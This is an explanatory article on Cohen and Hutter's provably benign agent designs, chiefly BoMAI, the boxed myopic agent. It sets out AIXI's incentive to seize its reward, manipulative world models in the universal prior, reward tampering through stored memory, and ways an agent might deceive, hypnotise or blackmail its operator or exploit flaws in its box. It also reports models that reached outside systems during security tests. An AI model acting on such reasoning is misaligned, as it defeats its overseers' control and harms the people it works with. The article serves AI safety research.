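# Provable benignity in boxed, myopic and pessimistic agents with universal-prior world models

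## Universal-prior agents and manipulative world models

Research on provable benignity tries to specify an artificial agent precisely enough to prove that it will not seek power over people or cause an unprecedented disaster. The computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Michael Cohen, with several colleagues, have published three main designs of this kind. A boxed agent works in a sealed room and maximizes reward only within short episodes. A pessimistic agent judges its plans by the worst of its leading hypotheses, and defers to a human mentor when the mentor's prospects look better. An imitator copies a human and asks for help when its leading models of that human disagree. In their ideal form, these agents are far beyond what any real computer could run. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) argues for studying them anyway, because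 "future AI" is too informal a concept to evaluate and must be replaced with a well-defined algorithm before anyone can prove anything about it.

### Learning with every computable model

The designs share a framework with AIXI, Hutter's earlier ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its environment as two machines that exchange symbols in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards. Each machine has a working memory that the other cannot read. This separation simplifies the mathematics, but it is unrealistic because a real agent's hardware is part of the world it acts on.

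A world model is a hypothesis about the environment. Given the history (all past actions, observations and rewards) and the agent's next action, it assigns a probability to every possible observation and reward. It need not contain anything a person would recognize as a picture of the world, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, treat it as a black box. The true model, μ, assigns exactly the same probabilities as the real environment. An agent that knew μ would only have to work out the expected reward of each way of acting and pick the best. Real agents do not know μ, so Hutter's solution lets the agent consider every world model that a computer program can express.

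An agent cannot give every possible world model equal weight, because there are infinitely many. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, gives each model a starting weight that depends on the length of its program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that model themselves and one another, gives a precise version. It takes all "lower semicomputable semimeasures", meaning all assignments of probability that some program can approximate from below, where the probabilities may add up to less than one because some programs never finish. It lists them and gives the model at place i the weight 2^−K(i), where K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs i. Every extra bit halves the weight. Lengths depend on the programming language, but switching languages changes them by no more than a fixed number of bits.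 Running time does not affect the weight, so a short program that would need longer than the age of the universe to run gets more weight than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second.

Experience then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. Let h be the history, w(ν) the prior weight of a model ν, and ν(h) the probability that ν gave to the observations and rewards in h, taking the actions as given. The new weight is

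w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the sum of w(ν) · ν(h) over all models.

Models that gave high probability to what happened gain weight, and the others lose it. AIXI plans with the Bayes mixture, ξ, which averages the predictions of all models by their current weight. The boxed agent instead picks a most probable model, meaning one with the highest current weight, and plans as if it were true.

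The mixture has a much stronger guarantee than the most probable model. Since ξ(h) is a sum of positive terms, it is never smaller than the true model's term, w(μ) · μ(h). Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total surprise, in bits, can exceed the true model's by at most log₂(1/w(μ)). If the true model has weight 2⁻⁵⁰, the excess is at most 50 bits over all time. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that presents the imitator, Cohen notes that the most probable model's errors can grow in proportion to 1/w(μ), because each model ranked above the true one might in turn become the most probable and err once. With the same weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, that allows about a thousand trillion errors. Cohen finds this worst case preposterous in practice, since a large share of the wrong models would fail together on early data, although the theorem alone does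 not exclude it.

Both guarantees require w(μ) to be above zero, an assumption called prior support. The theorems about the boxed agent's competence all rest on this assumption and on the mentor's true policy also having positive weight. If the environment is computable, the universal prior satisfies prior support. But the class is so large that, as Cohen and colleagues say of the boxed agent, it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many other worlds.

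Another problem is that an agent inside the world cannot contain a complete simulation of a world that contains the agent. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* addresses this with a model of everything outside the computer, conditional on the computer's walls holding. This model gives the same probabilities as a model of everything, and so counts as equally true, but only as long as the walls do hold.

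### Why AIXI would seize its reward

AIXI replaces the unknown μ in the ordinary formula for expected reward with the Bayes mixture. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. AIXI is uncomputable, and the computing time for his time-limited variant doubles with each additional bit of allowed program length.

People who reward such an agent for completing a task assume that completing it earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. Cohen and colleagues explain why this assumption fails for a capable enough agent. In one of AIXI's models, reward depends on which key somebody presses at a certain computer. That model is true, so it will probably come to have most of the weight. If there is then a way for AIXI to take control of that computer, keep people from taking it back and set its own reward to the maximum for the rest of its lifetime, AIXI would find it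 and do it.

Whether a takeover is an agent's best plan can depend on how many future steps it counts reward over. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, while a takeover yields nothing for 1,000 steps and then 1 per step forever if it succeeds, or nothing if it fails. Over a million steps, honest work yields 800,000 and a successful takeover yields 999,000, so attempting a takeover is the better plan if its chance of success is above roughly 80%. Over a 1,000-step episode, honest work yields 800 and even a successful takeover yields nothing. The boxed agent's design uses short episodes for this reason.

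Cohen and colleagues describe reward hijacking as the correct behavior for a reward maximizer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) reports that Hutter's 2005 book discusses how AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from humans, might increase that reward by manipulating or threatening them. The argument that an agent would behave this way holds only if there is a feasible route to power and the agent's models correctly predict what would happen along that route, which it has never tried.

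### Accurate models with reward in the wrong place

A shorter horizon removes the motive only if the agent's world model is right about where reward comes from. Suppose an operator types in a reward, the computer stores the number in a memory cell, and the agent reads the cell. One world model might treat reward as the number the operator typed, and another as the number in the cell. As long as nobody tampers with the cell, both models give the same probability to every observation, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor and the ratio between the weights stays at its prior value. But an agent that plans with the first model has to satisfy the operator to get reward, while one that plans with the second could also get the cell changed.

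In this case the more dangerous model is also the more accurate one, so better learning does not solve the problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. Some physical program has to turn information about the world into the number that the agent maximizes, and the agent may have an incentive to alter that program or its output. The paper cites a real-life precedent from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. People easily understand how such shortcuts produce reward, and according to the paper there is no reason in principle why an advanced learner could not understand it too.

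Ordinary experience leaves the question open because it tests only a world model's on-policy predictions, which concern the consequences of actions the agent takes. It never tests off-policy predictions, which concern actions the agent does not take. The accuracy theorems in Cohen and colleagues cover the behaviour of the agent and its mentor, but not what would follow if the agent did something that neither of them does, such as arranging for a stranger to rewrite a memory cell.

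### Models that contain reasoners

A manipulative world model makes predictions that are, in effect, chosen to steer the agent. The literature also calls such models "malign" or "treacherous". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 post for the surprising claim that a prior based only on program length contains them. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expanded the argument and collected objections to it.

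Very short programs can simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, can be written in a handful of bytes. In some simple universe of this sort, intelligent beings with goals would probably evolve and, given enough time, come to control much of their surroundings. The universal prior does not penalize running time, so a program loses no weight by simulating these beings for aeons. To serve as a world model, the program also needs a rule for reading data out of its universe, such as "report the state of this cell at these intervals".

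If the inhabitants find that their physics is simple, they can infer that a short program describes their universe, and therefore that it carries weight in the predictions of anyone anywhere who uses a universal prior. Some of those users will be making important decisions. To influence such a decision, the inhabitants could simulate the user's world and arrange for the simple channels in their own universe to carry the data the user is about to see. They would keep the match exact until the decision arrives, then change the data to suit themselves.

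Although roundabout, this way of predicting our world may take a shorter program than modelling it directly. Xu illustrates this with a toy programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to write a single command, with each character repeated ten times, that runs the rest as ordinary Python. The shortest route to a result can thus pass through a different system, with different security properties. The direct model of our world also needs a lot of code to pick out one sensor on one planet in a vast universe. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, compares the length of a description of the physics of the simulators' universe with the length of a pointer to our planet and our predictor. The simulators care only about decision-makers, so their program doesn't have to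 spell out most of the pointer.

One reply is that a hidden agenda makes a theory less probable under the prior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", argues that ten extra bits of agentic instructions cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, and that any such addition also risks worse predictions. This reply has some force for the models in that paper, which are networks of causal variables with few direct links, but it is weaker for the universal prior. Xu points out that the agenda adds no length to the program, because it emerges when the universe runs, much as human agendas emerged from physics. The agenda also requires good predictions up to the critical moment.

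The best reply disputes a different step, the inhabitants' control over what their program prints. Nothing inside the simulated universe reveals the printing rule, and for every program that prints a 1 in a given state, an equally short one prints a 0. The inhabitants would have to guess which of their acts, if any, affect the output, and they would never learn whether they had guessed right. Xu's partial answer is that they can send signals through many plausible channels at once, and that their printing rule only has to be simple compared with those of other good predictors. A program that reads one person's typing out of an entire simulated universe also needs a complicated rule. The reply still lowers the weight that manipulative models can plausibly have, but nobody has shown that this weight falls below the true model's.

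Wyeth, long a sceptic, guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice, but he no longer thinks the argument for malignity is obviously flawed. He changed his mind because of an unrealistic assumption in Hutter's two-machine picture. The universal prior has no built-in expectation that the predictor is a physical computer inside the world, so a hypothesis that accounts for the predictor's unusual vantage point gains more of an advantage than it should. He lists what the simulators would need, which includes simple physics, life that evolves early enough to be located with a short description, plenty of computing power, and a strong wish to influence other universes. He also argues that simply described moments become rare as time passes, so a predictor whose world keeps running undisturbed should eventually learn that nobody will intervene. That could take many years, and he grants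 that the possibility of intervention might affect decisions in the meantime.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment theorist, argues in a review of Xu's post that the problem requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated directly in terms of the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power to think about simulators. A powerful agent could meet all three conditions with a prior other than the universal one, even a prior that penalizes slow programs. If she is right, approximating the universal prior rather than using it exactly is not enough to make an agent safe.

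### The price of one error

Suppose the true model has prior weight 2⁻⁵⁰ and a manipulative one 2⁻⁴⁰, and ignore all others. The prior odds favor the manipulative model by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. While the two make the same predictions, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number, so the odds are still 1,024 to 1 after a billion correct predictions, and that record is no evidence of which model dominates the agent's predictions.

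Suppose the agent now faces the decision that the manipulation was meant to influence. The true model gives the actual outcome a probability close to 1, and the manipulative model gives it 1/1,000. When the agent has to act, the Bayes mixture gives that outcome a probability of about 1/500, so the agent acts on a forecast that is almost entirely wrong. The odds between the two models move to 1,024/1,000, or about even, only after the outcome is observed. The error adds about 9 bits of surprise, well within the 50 bits that the theorem allows.

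An agent that plans with the most probable model is even worse off. At odds of 1.024 to 1, the manipulative model is still more probable than the true one, so it would guide the next decision too. The true model would become more probable only after a second error of the same size, which would put the odds at nearly 1,000 to 1 in its favor.

A manipulative model loses less of its lead when its manipulation is subtler. If an event is really a fair coin toss and the model gives heads a probability of 40% instead of 50%, it loses about 0.03 bits on average, and it could do this some 340 times before its lead was gone. It may lose nothing by making a false off-policy prediction. If it falsely predicts ruin after some action, it can deter the agent from ever taking that action, and then no observation will expose the error.

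The figures 2⁻⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰ are illustrative, and researchers disagree widely about the real ratio. If the ratio were reversed, so that the true model had 1,024 times the weight of the manipulative model, the manipulative model would barely affect the forecast.

### What a proof has to exclude

Prior support and accurate prediction are not enough to prove benignity, because dangerous models can meet the same standard of accuracy as the true one. Where reward is misplaced, the proof must rule out the agent planning with a model in which changing the outside world raises its reward. Data cannot distinguish a harmless model from a harmful one when both fit equally well, so something else must, whether a feature of the prior or the agent's physical set-up.

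The proof has to rule out harm from a single well-timed error by a manipulative model. It could show that manipulative models lose their weight before any decision that matters, or that the agent's rule for acting makes their errors harmless, for instance by handing the decision to a human whenever heavily weighted models disagree. A bound on the total number of errors shows neither, because a single error was enough for manipulation in the worked example.

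## The boxed agent: sealed room, short episodes, human mentor

Cohen and colleagues call their boxed agent BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. They designed it so that taking power in the outside world would earn it no reward, and a human mentor does the exploring it needs in order to learn.

### How an episode runs

BoMAI runs in episodes of m steps. At each step it puts a text of limited length on a screen, and a human operator types back a text and a reward between 0 and 1. Unless the mentor is in charge, an episode goes as follows:

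1. The agent finds a most probable model, given everything that happened in all earlier episodes.
2. With that model, it works out the expected total reward of every policy for the coming m steps. A policy fixes what to do after each possible sequence of replies.
3. It follows the policy with the highest total until the episode ends.

The agent learns from its entire history, and only its planning is short-sighted. Given a choice between a plan that loses one point of reward today but gains a thousand next week and a plan that does neither, it chooses the second.

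The operator judges work that no program can score, such as an argument or a research proposal. Cohen and colleagues stress that a human operator widens the range of possible tasks and is not a safety measure. For simple tasks, an automatic scorer could replace the operator.

### The room and its walls

The computer and the operator share a room with one door. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first completes the episode by recording a reward of 0 and an empty text for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and begins it, and the door then locks again. A time limit ensures that no episode lasts forever. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs a formally verified operating system, one whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification.

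BoMAI's operator is sealed in with the machine, so even an operator the agent has completely won over cannot act for it outside until the episode's rewards are final. Many discussions of boxed AI instead imagine a machine that talks through a screen to people outside, which leaves a channel to the world open.

Cohen and colleagues propose a building that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box wrapped in a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic radiation. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box, and opens the door by blocking another. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory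 and sets off explosives. Cohen and colleagues think the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

The case for this box assumes that information can travel only by matter waves such as sound, by packets of matter, by light or by gravitational waves. It also assumes that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes, and cannot control any emission of massive particles that pass through glass. Sound is the hardest channel to close because, on Earth, something solid has to hold up the glass box. The proposed support damps vibrations at one end and adds random noise at the other, so the little energy a human body can produce is lost in the noise. More exotic channels carry almost no information. Someone outside with superb neutrino detectors could in principle track the operator's movements, but a typical person blocks about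 one neutrino every few years. The argument limits how many bits can leak in an episode but does not prove that none can.

Cohen presented an early version of the agent in the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). One commenter objected that nobody can prove something physically impossible except under a given model of physics, and that a superintelligent agent might know better physics than its builders. Cohen replied that one can still assign a probability to the physical assumptions, and that he thought an unknown channel was quite unlikely to be open to a human or a computer in isolation.

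Ordinary mistakes may threaten the box more than new physics does. In four incidents that Anthropic (2026) examined, models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, although their prompts ruled this out. BoMAI's box is far stricter than those test environments, but its guarantee also depends on people building and configuring it correctly.

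### Why outside influence earns nothing

Cohen and colleagues draw the set-up as a causal diagram. Within an episode, the agent's actions affect the state of the room, which determines the observations and rewards. The room and the outside world can affect each other only between episodes, when the operator can come and go. An action in episode 5 can therefore change the outside world and, through it, the rewards of episode 6, but it can't affect the rewards of episode 5 through the outside world.

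The argument that the agent has no use for outside power follows in four steps:

1. BoMAI picks its actions for the sake of reward in the current episode alone.
2. Nothing it does can reach the outside world before the operator leaves, and leaving ends the episode.
3. The operator has by then given every reward that the episode will ever contain.
4. No effect on the outside world can therefore help the agent get more of the reward it is after.

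The argument depends on both the box and the short horizon. If a boxed agent counted reward over its whole lifetime, it could gain by sending the operator out to arrange a better future for it. A short-sighted agent with an internet connection could gain by hiring someone to alter its rewards before the episode ends.

Cohen said that the agent lacks outside goals if and only if the box is secure. This was a reply to a commenter on the 2019 post who thought the box was redundant, because the walls need not be secure if the agent does not want to get out, and the agent need not be safe if it cannot get out. The walls are meant to make outside influence useless to the agent, rather than to restrain an agent that wants to escape. If the box is not secure during an episode, the second step fails, and the agent may acquire the motive that the design was supposed to remove.

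The argument does not rule out the agent seeking power inside the room, including over the operator. It also does not rule out effects on the outside world that the agent did not intend, since the operator has to carry useful answers out of the room.

### When the mentor takes over

An agent that always follows its current best plan may never discover a better one, so it has to explore. BoMAI leaves all exploration to the mentor, who chooses every action in an exploratory episode. The operator, a different person, still gives the rewards. In the forum discussion, Cohen explains that he did not let the agent explore by itself because any exploration rule clever enough to work in an arbitrary world would make it insatiably curious. It would have to try killing everyone just to check that this is not "a weird cheat code".

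BoMAI learns about the mentor as it learns about the world. It gives a prior weight to every policy in a large class of policies that the mentor might be following, and updates those weights whenever the mentor acts. Before each episode, it calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor together if the mentor takes over. The measure is the expected information gain, IG, which is the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between its weights after such an episode and its weights now. The mentor then takes over with probability

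p = min(1, η · IG),

where η is a positive constant that the designers choose.

Suppose that η is 0.1, that only two equally probable hypotheses remain, and that one mentor-run episode would settle which is true. The expected gain is one bit, so the mentor takes over with a probability of 10%. If the agent is already 99% sure of one hypothesis, the expected gain falls to about 0.08 bits and the probability to 0.8%. The agent asks for help less often as it expects to learn less from the mentor's episodes.

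### Four theorems about learning

Cohen and colleagues prove four theorems about what BoMAI learns. All four require prior support and a prior with finite entropy, which means that the agent's initial uncertainty, measured in bits, is finite.

**Limited exploration.** Theorem 1 puts a limit on the exploration probabilities: the expected sum of their squares, over all episodes, is at most

η · Ent(w) / (w(mentor) · w(μ)).

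Here Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, w(mentor) is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy, and w(μ) is that of the true model. Because p is at most η · IG, a mentor-run episode has an expected information gain of at least p/η. The mentor runs the episode with probability p, so the expected gain per episode is at least p²/η. The expected gains from all episodes add up to at most the agent's initial uncertainty, Ent(w), so the agent expects the sum of p² to be at most η · Ent(w). This expectation is an average over every combination of world and mentor, in which the true combination has weight w(mentor) · w(μ). Since no term is negative, the sum in the true world can exceed the average by at most a factor of 1/(w(mentor) · w(μ)).

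If B is the bound, then the mentor runs on average at most √(N · B) of the first N episodes. With B at one million, that is at most 10% of the first hundred million episodes and 1% of the first ten billion. But B could be much larger. If the true model has weight 2⁻⁵⁰ and the mentor's policy 2⁻³⁰, B is about 10²⁴ times η · Ent(w), so the formula sets no useful limit for any number of episodes that people could run.

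The theorem also leaves open whether the mentor will ever stop being needed, because probabilities can add up to infinity even when their squares have a finite sum. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, or that the owners could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's work, though they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

By Theorem 2, the most probable model's predictions of what happens when the mentor acts converge to the true probabilities. Suppose instead that, for some course of events, the model's probability kept differing from the true one by at least ε. Seeing that course of events in a mentor-run episode would shift the weights noticeably, so neither the expected information gain nor the exploration probability could fall to zero. But by Theorem 1 the exploration probability does tend to zero, so errors of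 that size must eventually stop.

The proof shows that when the agent's error is ε, its exploration probability, if below 1, is at least ½ · η · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))², where z is the lowest weight that the true combination of world and mentor ever has. With z at 1% and an error of ten percentage points, this lower bound is about η · 10⁻¹⁰. The agent can therefore be seriously wrong even when its exploration probability is tiny, and because it does not know z, it cannot work out how wrong it might still be.

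**Accurate predictions about the agent's own plans** Theorem 3 extends the same convergence to the policy BoMAI follows when the mentor is not in charge. It relies on Hutter's earlier result that the most probable model's predictions converge to the truth in any sequence, provided the true model has positive prior weight. Because exploration declines toward zero, BoMAI's own plans eventually make up most of the sequence, so the predictions about them must also become accurate.

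**Reward at the mentor's level.** Theorem 4 combines these results to show that, in the limit, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least what the mentor would get. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 8.0 for BoMAI's plan and 7.5 for the mentor's way of acting, and both predictions are within 0.1 of the truth. The plan is then worth at least 7.9 and the mentor's way at most 7.6. BoMAI always picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, so it can fall short of the mentor by at most the sum of the two prediction errors, and both errors shrink to zero.

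Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence. They expect BoMAI to be vastly superhuman, because it would draw every available conclusion from its observations, which no human comes close to doing. An operator who supplied enough relevant data might get a groundbreaking proposal for cancer research even if the mentor knew little about cancer. The theorem does not prove this conjecture. A plan better than both the mentor's and BoMAI's could remain untried forever if the model wrongly rates it low.

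The comparison with the mentor also starts from the history that BoMAI has produced. If an early mistake burned down the laboratory, the theorem compares BoMAI with a mentor who takes over after the fire, not with one who was in charge from the start. The guarantee of human-level reward therefore doesn't rule out irreversible mistakes before BoMAI reaches that level.

### Rewards stored in silicon

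The four-step argument describes the real room, but BoMAI plans with a learned model, and accurate on-policy predictions do not determine where that model locates reward. Cohen and colleagues point out that the rewards of a finished episode are stored in computer memory, which people can alter. The agent might consider tricking the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that tampers with the memory cell where a reward is stored.

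Whether this looks worthwhile depends on what the model treats as the reward. Suppose good work earns 8 points in a 10-step episode. BoMAI could instead spend part of the episode persuading the operator to run a certain program later, but the distracted operator would then type in only 6 points. If the model treats the reward as the number the operator types, the plan is worth 6, and BoMAI rejects it. If the model treats the reward as the number the memory cell ends up holding, the plan is worth 10 if it succeeds and 6 if it fails. With a 90% chance of success, its expected value is 9.6, so BoMAI adopts it.

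The third step of the argument fails inside the agent's model, although it still holds in the room if reward means what the operator gives. Cohen and colleagues conclude informally that "nice" properties of a causal diagram are not enough to make the agent in it behave nicely. To address this, they use a prior that penalizes models for the memory they use during an episode, so a model that tracks the outside world during that time starts with less weight.

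### Answers that convince

Even with the right model of reward, BoMAI is rewarded for answers that satisfy the operator, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. Paul Christiano raised this as a practical weakness in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, because someone who relied on answers that merely look good would fall behind rivals whose AI advisers work under fewer restrictions.

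The door rule makes outside influence worthless to the agent, but it also biases the agent against telling the operator anything that requires leaving. Wei Dai, another participant, imagined an operator who lists some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. Suppose the operator asks at step 2 of 10 and the true answer is yes. An honest reply earns at most 1 point before the operator rushes out, and every later step scores 0. A reassuring "no" keeps the operator in the room and, at 0.8 points per step, earns 7.2 in total.

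Cohen accepted the example as a limit on the tasks BoMAI can do. The operator must be able to score the result without leaving the room, which is possible for "give a plausible answer" but not for "give the true answer" when the question is hard. Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode, and Cohen agreed that entering it could also end the episode. This would remove the agent's reason to keep the operator in the room, but the operator would still have to score the diagnosis before learning whether it was right.

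Cohen and colleagues argue that deception of this kind is not dangerous, so people can correct it by trial and error, as they do with present AI systems. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, its evaluators learn from it and can go back in with a new one and ask for the best argument that it will fail. Each round makes them better judges. Dai objected that the argument against a proposal is just as likely to be chosen for its persuasiveness, so it needs a counter-argument, which needs another. With three plausible arguments at each turn, ten turns produce 59,049 lines of debate to check. Cohen conceded that the number grows exponentially but expected a practised operator to learn to dismiss bad reasoning more readily than good, which would make sound reasoning a good way to convince the operator.

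### A captured operator

BoMAI might do more than persuade the operator of a wrong answer. Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, given long enough episodes and answers, its best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it, such as talking the operator into a world view that calls for giving the agent maximum reward. He also objected to calling such an agent "benign", and Cohen changed the paper's title to use "unambitious" instead.

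Dai worried more that an operator might leave with a bad but extremely persuasive set of ideas and spread it, which could do lasting damage to humanity's future even though the agent never aimed to. Cohen replied that extinction would be a surprising outcome, and that surprising outcomes rarely happen when nothing is selecting for them. Most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world, and BoMAI has no reason to teach the operator how. This makes a catastrophe less likely than it would be with an agent that aimed for one, but does not rule it out. BoMAI does select for an operator's devotion, and the theorems don't cover what devoted operators do after leaving the room.

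One proposed safeguard is a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode or cancel its rewards at the first sign of manipulation. Cohen thought people could improve such arrangements after each failure. Dai answered that repeated repairs are risky because the agent responds to each blocked method by trying another, and one of them might be catastrophic. Dai's objection matters because trial and error is acceptable only if no single error is disastrous, and the two did not settle whether that condition holds.

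Another commenter saw a trade-off in making the operator harder to manipulate. BoMAI will never solve a problem that is harder than manipulating its operator, since manipulation would then be the easier way to get the reward. An operator who is harder to manipulate removes that limit, but also makes every other route to the reward more attractive, including exploiting a flaw in the box. Cohen thinks this is dangerous only if the box is insecure.

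Cohen and colleagues regard blackmail as more serious than deception. BoMAI could threaten damage in the outside world unless the operator complies, and since it does not care about that world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat. They mainly reply that the agent can affect the outside only through what the operator does there, so a threatened operator can escape the threat by doing nothing. They add that a threat of global catastrophe would probably not be the most credible one available.

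The reply works for an open threat, where the operator knows there is something to avoid. It works less well if the operator might carry out the harm unknowingly, for instance by building a device that the agent designed. To be safe, the operator would then have to avoid acting on anything from that episode, including the work the agent was there to do.

### Debate and enlightenment

Two variants of BoMAI aim at correct answers rather than convincing ones. One adapts AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei. The operator asks a yes-or-no question and two agents argue over it, one rewarded if the operator decides "yes" and the other if the operator decides "no". Without a box, either agent could gain by seizing power and settling the debate in its own favour. Cohen and colleagues therefore put both agents in the sealed room with the operator and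 make both lose if the door opens before the debate is over.

Debate helps only if misleading a judge is harder than exposing an attempt to mislead one. Dai tested this premise with a case in which debater A is losing and warns the judge that reading any more from its opponent, B, will let B take over the judge's mind. The judge cannot safely ask B for a reply. Cohen suggested that the judge stop reading B and give A a 25% chance of winning. Dai pointed out that B could then attack the judge's mind and still win 75% of the time after A had exposed the attack. Cohen then suggested requiring A to refute B in words. This suggestion depends on the same premise, because it fails if the human mind has a weakness that a text can exploit as soon as the judge reads it. Dai found no argument for the premise in the debate paper, and Cohen had little to add.

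The other variant replaces the operator's rewards with a reward for making the operator a better forecaster. Each episode ends with a description of a possible event, and the operator types in how probable it is. A separate log records how earlier events turned out. BoMAI predicts the log as a sequence that its actions cannot affect, so it expects no gain from making an event come true. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that the operator gave to the outcome the log is expected to show.

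This rule discourages exaggeration. Suppose BoMAI expects an event with 90% probability and the operator, without its influence, would say 60%. With base-2 logarithms, the expected score is −0.80. Bringing the operator to 90% raises it to −0.47, but persuading the operator to say 99% lowers it to −0.68. The agent's expected score is highest when the operator gives the same probability as the agent.

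A good score does not guarantee a useful answer. Cohen describes an earlier version of this idea in the forum discussion and says he has no great confidence in it. If the operator asked that agent how to cure cancer, it might reply that the operator has bigger gaps in economics and teach that instead, because the forecasting questions need not be about cancer. Drawing them from the same topic as the operator's question might help. The variant still needs the sealed room, because an agent with access to the outside could raise its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

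## The memory penalty and the proof of eventual benignity

Since experience cannot distinguish a model that bases reward on what the operator types from one that bases it on what the memory cell holds, the prior has to favor the first. A prior based only on program length could favor either one. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a prior that penalizes memory use during an episode, because they expect the dangerous model to need more of it.

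### A machine with two phases

Each world model in this prior is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine steps through a fixed set of internal states while it reads and writes symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. The machines in this design have five tapes:

- The action tape lists the agent's actions. The machine can only read it, in order.
- The noise tape holds an endless series of random bits, which let the machine make chance predictions. It is also read-only.
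- The output tape takes the machine's predictions. The machine can write on it but never go back.
- The bounded work tape has ℓ cells of one bit each, which the machine can read and rewrite freely.
- The unbounded work tape works the same way but has no end.

Whenever the machine moves on to the next action, a fixed code translates the bits it has printed since the previous action into an observation and a reward. The model's probability for a series of observations and rewards is the probability that a random noise tape makes the machine print exactly that series.

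The machine alternates between two phases. In the episode phase, it cannot move along the unbounded tape, so it has to work with its internal states and the ℓ bounded cells. After m actions, which make up one episode, it enters the inter-episode phase, where it can use the unbounded tape for any length of time but cannot print. Reading the next action starts the next episode phase. If a machine never reads the next action, the model predicts a blank symbol that no operator can enter, so the next real observation rules the model out.

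### Postponing the outside world

The true model needs little bounded memory because the room is sealed during each episode. If a storm breaks out during episode 5, it cannot affect the room until the door opens, so the model can compute what happened outside after the episode, on the unbounded tape. During the episode, it only has to keep track of the room. Cohen and colleagues point out that a finite number of cells is enough for this, because a sealed room has a finite number of possible configurations.

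A model that takes its reward from the memory cell must compute events in the outside world before the episode phase ends. Suppose it takes the reward for each step to be whatever the cell holds just before the agent's next action. For the last step of an episode, that moment comes after the operator has been outside, where the agent's words may have led somebody to change the cell. But the model must print this reward before the episode phase ends, and it can use the unbounded tape only afterwards. It therefore has to work out the operator's effect on the outside world within the ℓ cells of its bounded tape, while also tracking the room. Any table of results prepared in advance would have to fit in those same cells.

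### The formula

The prior weight of a world model ν is

w(ν) ∝ β^Space(ν) / (S² · N_S), with Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since a constant scales all the weights so that they add up to one. The other symbols are:

- ℓ is the number of cells on the bounded tape.
- S is the number of internal states of the machine, a measure of the size of its program.
- N_S is the number of different machines with S states, which grows at least exponentially with S.
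- β is the memory penalty, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

Dividing by N_S splits the weight of each program size equally among all machines of that size, so a machine with a larger program gets less weight. The factor 1/S² keeps the sum over all sizes finite. The term log₂ S measures the memory held in the internal states, because a machine with twice as many states can remember one more bit. Cohen and colleagues prove that this prior has finite entropy for every β below 1, so the four learning theorems apply to it.

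Ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if β is 1/2, and by 10¹⁰ if β is 1/10. A β of 1/2 may penalize memory too weakly. Suppose the dangerous model needs 20 more cells than the true one, but its program is simple enough to give it an advantage of 2⁵⁰⁰ from the factor 1/(S² · N_S). With β at 1/2, the memory penalty divides that advantage by only 2²⁰, leaving 2⁴⁸⁰. The true model gets more weight only if β is below 2⁻²⁵, a penalty of more than 25 bits per cell. The penalty has to outweigh the dangerous model's advantage in simplicity, but not any advantage in accuracy, because the two models are equally accurate.

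### What counts as benign

Informally, a world model is benign if its reward does not depend on anything that the current episode's actions could have changed outside the room. But a model consists only of probabilities, which events in the world do not cause, so Cohen and colleagues define benignity through the real-world quantity that the model's reward matches.

The argument starts with a real-world feature, which is anything about the world that one could in principle score from 0 to 1. Formally, it is a partial function F from states of the real world to the interval [0, 1], so F need not have a value in every state. An example is the number the operator has typed since the agent's last action. The feature must also be properly timed, meaning that whatever the agent does, F has a value at some moment between any two consecutive actions. F(i, j) is its first value after action j of episode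 i.

A world model models F if its rewards have the same probability distribution as F in the real world, at every step and for every possible sequence of actions, including sequences the agent will never try. An agent that maximizes reward in such a model is, in effect, maximizing F in the world.

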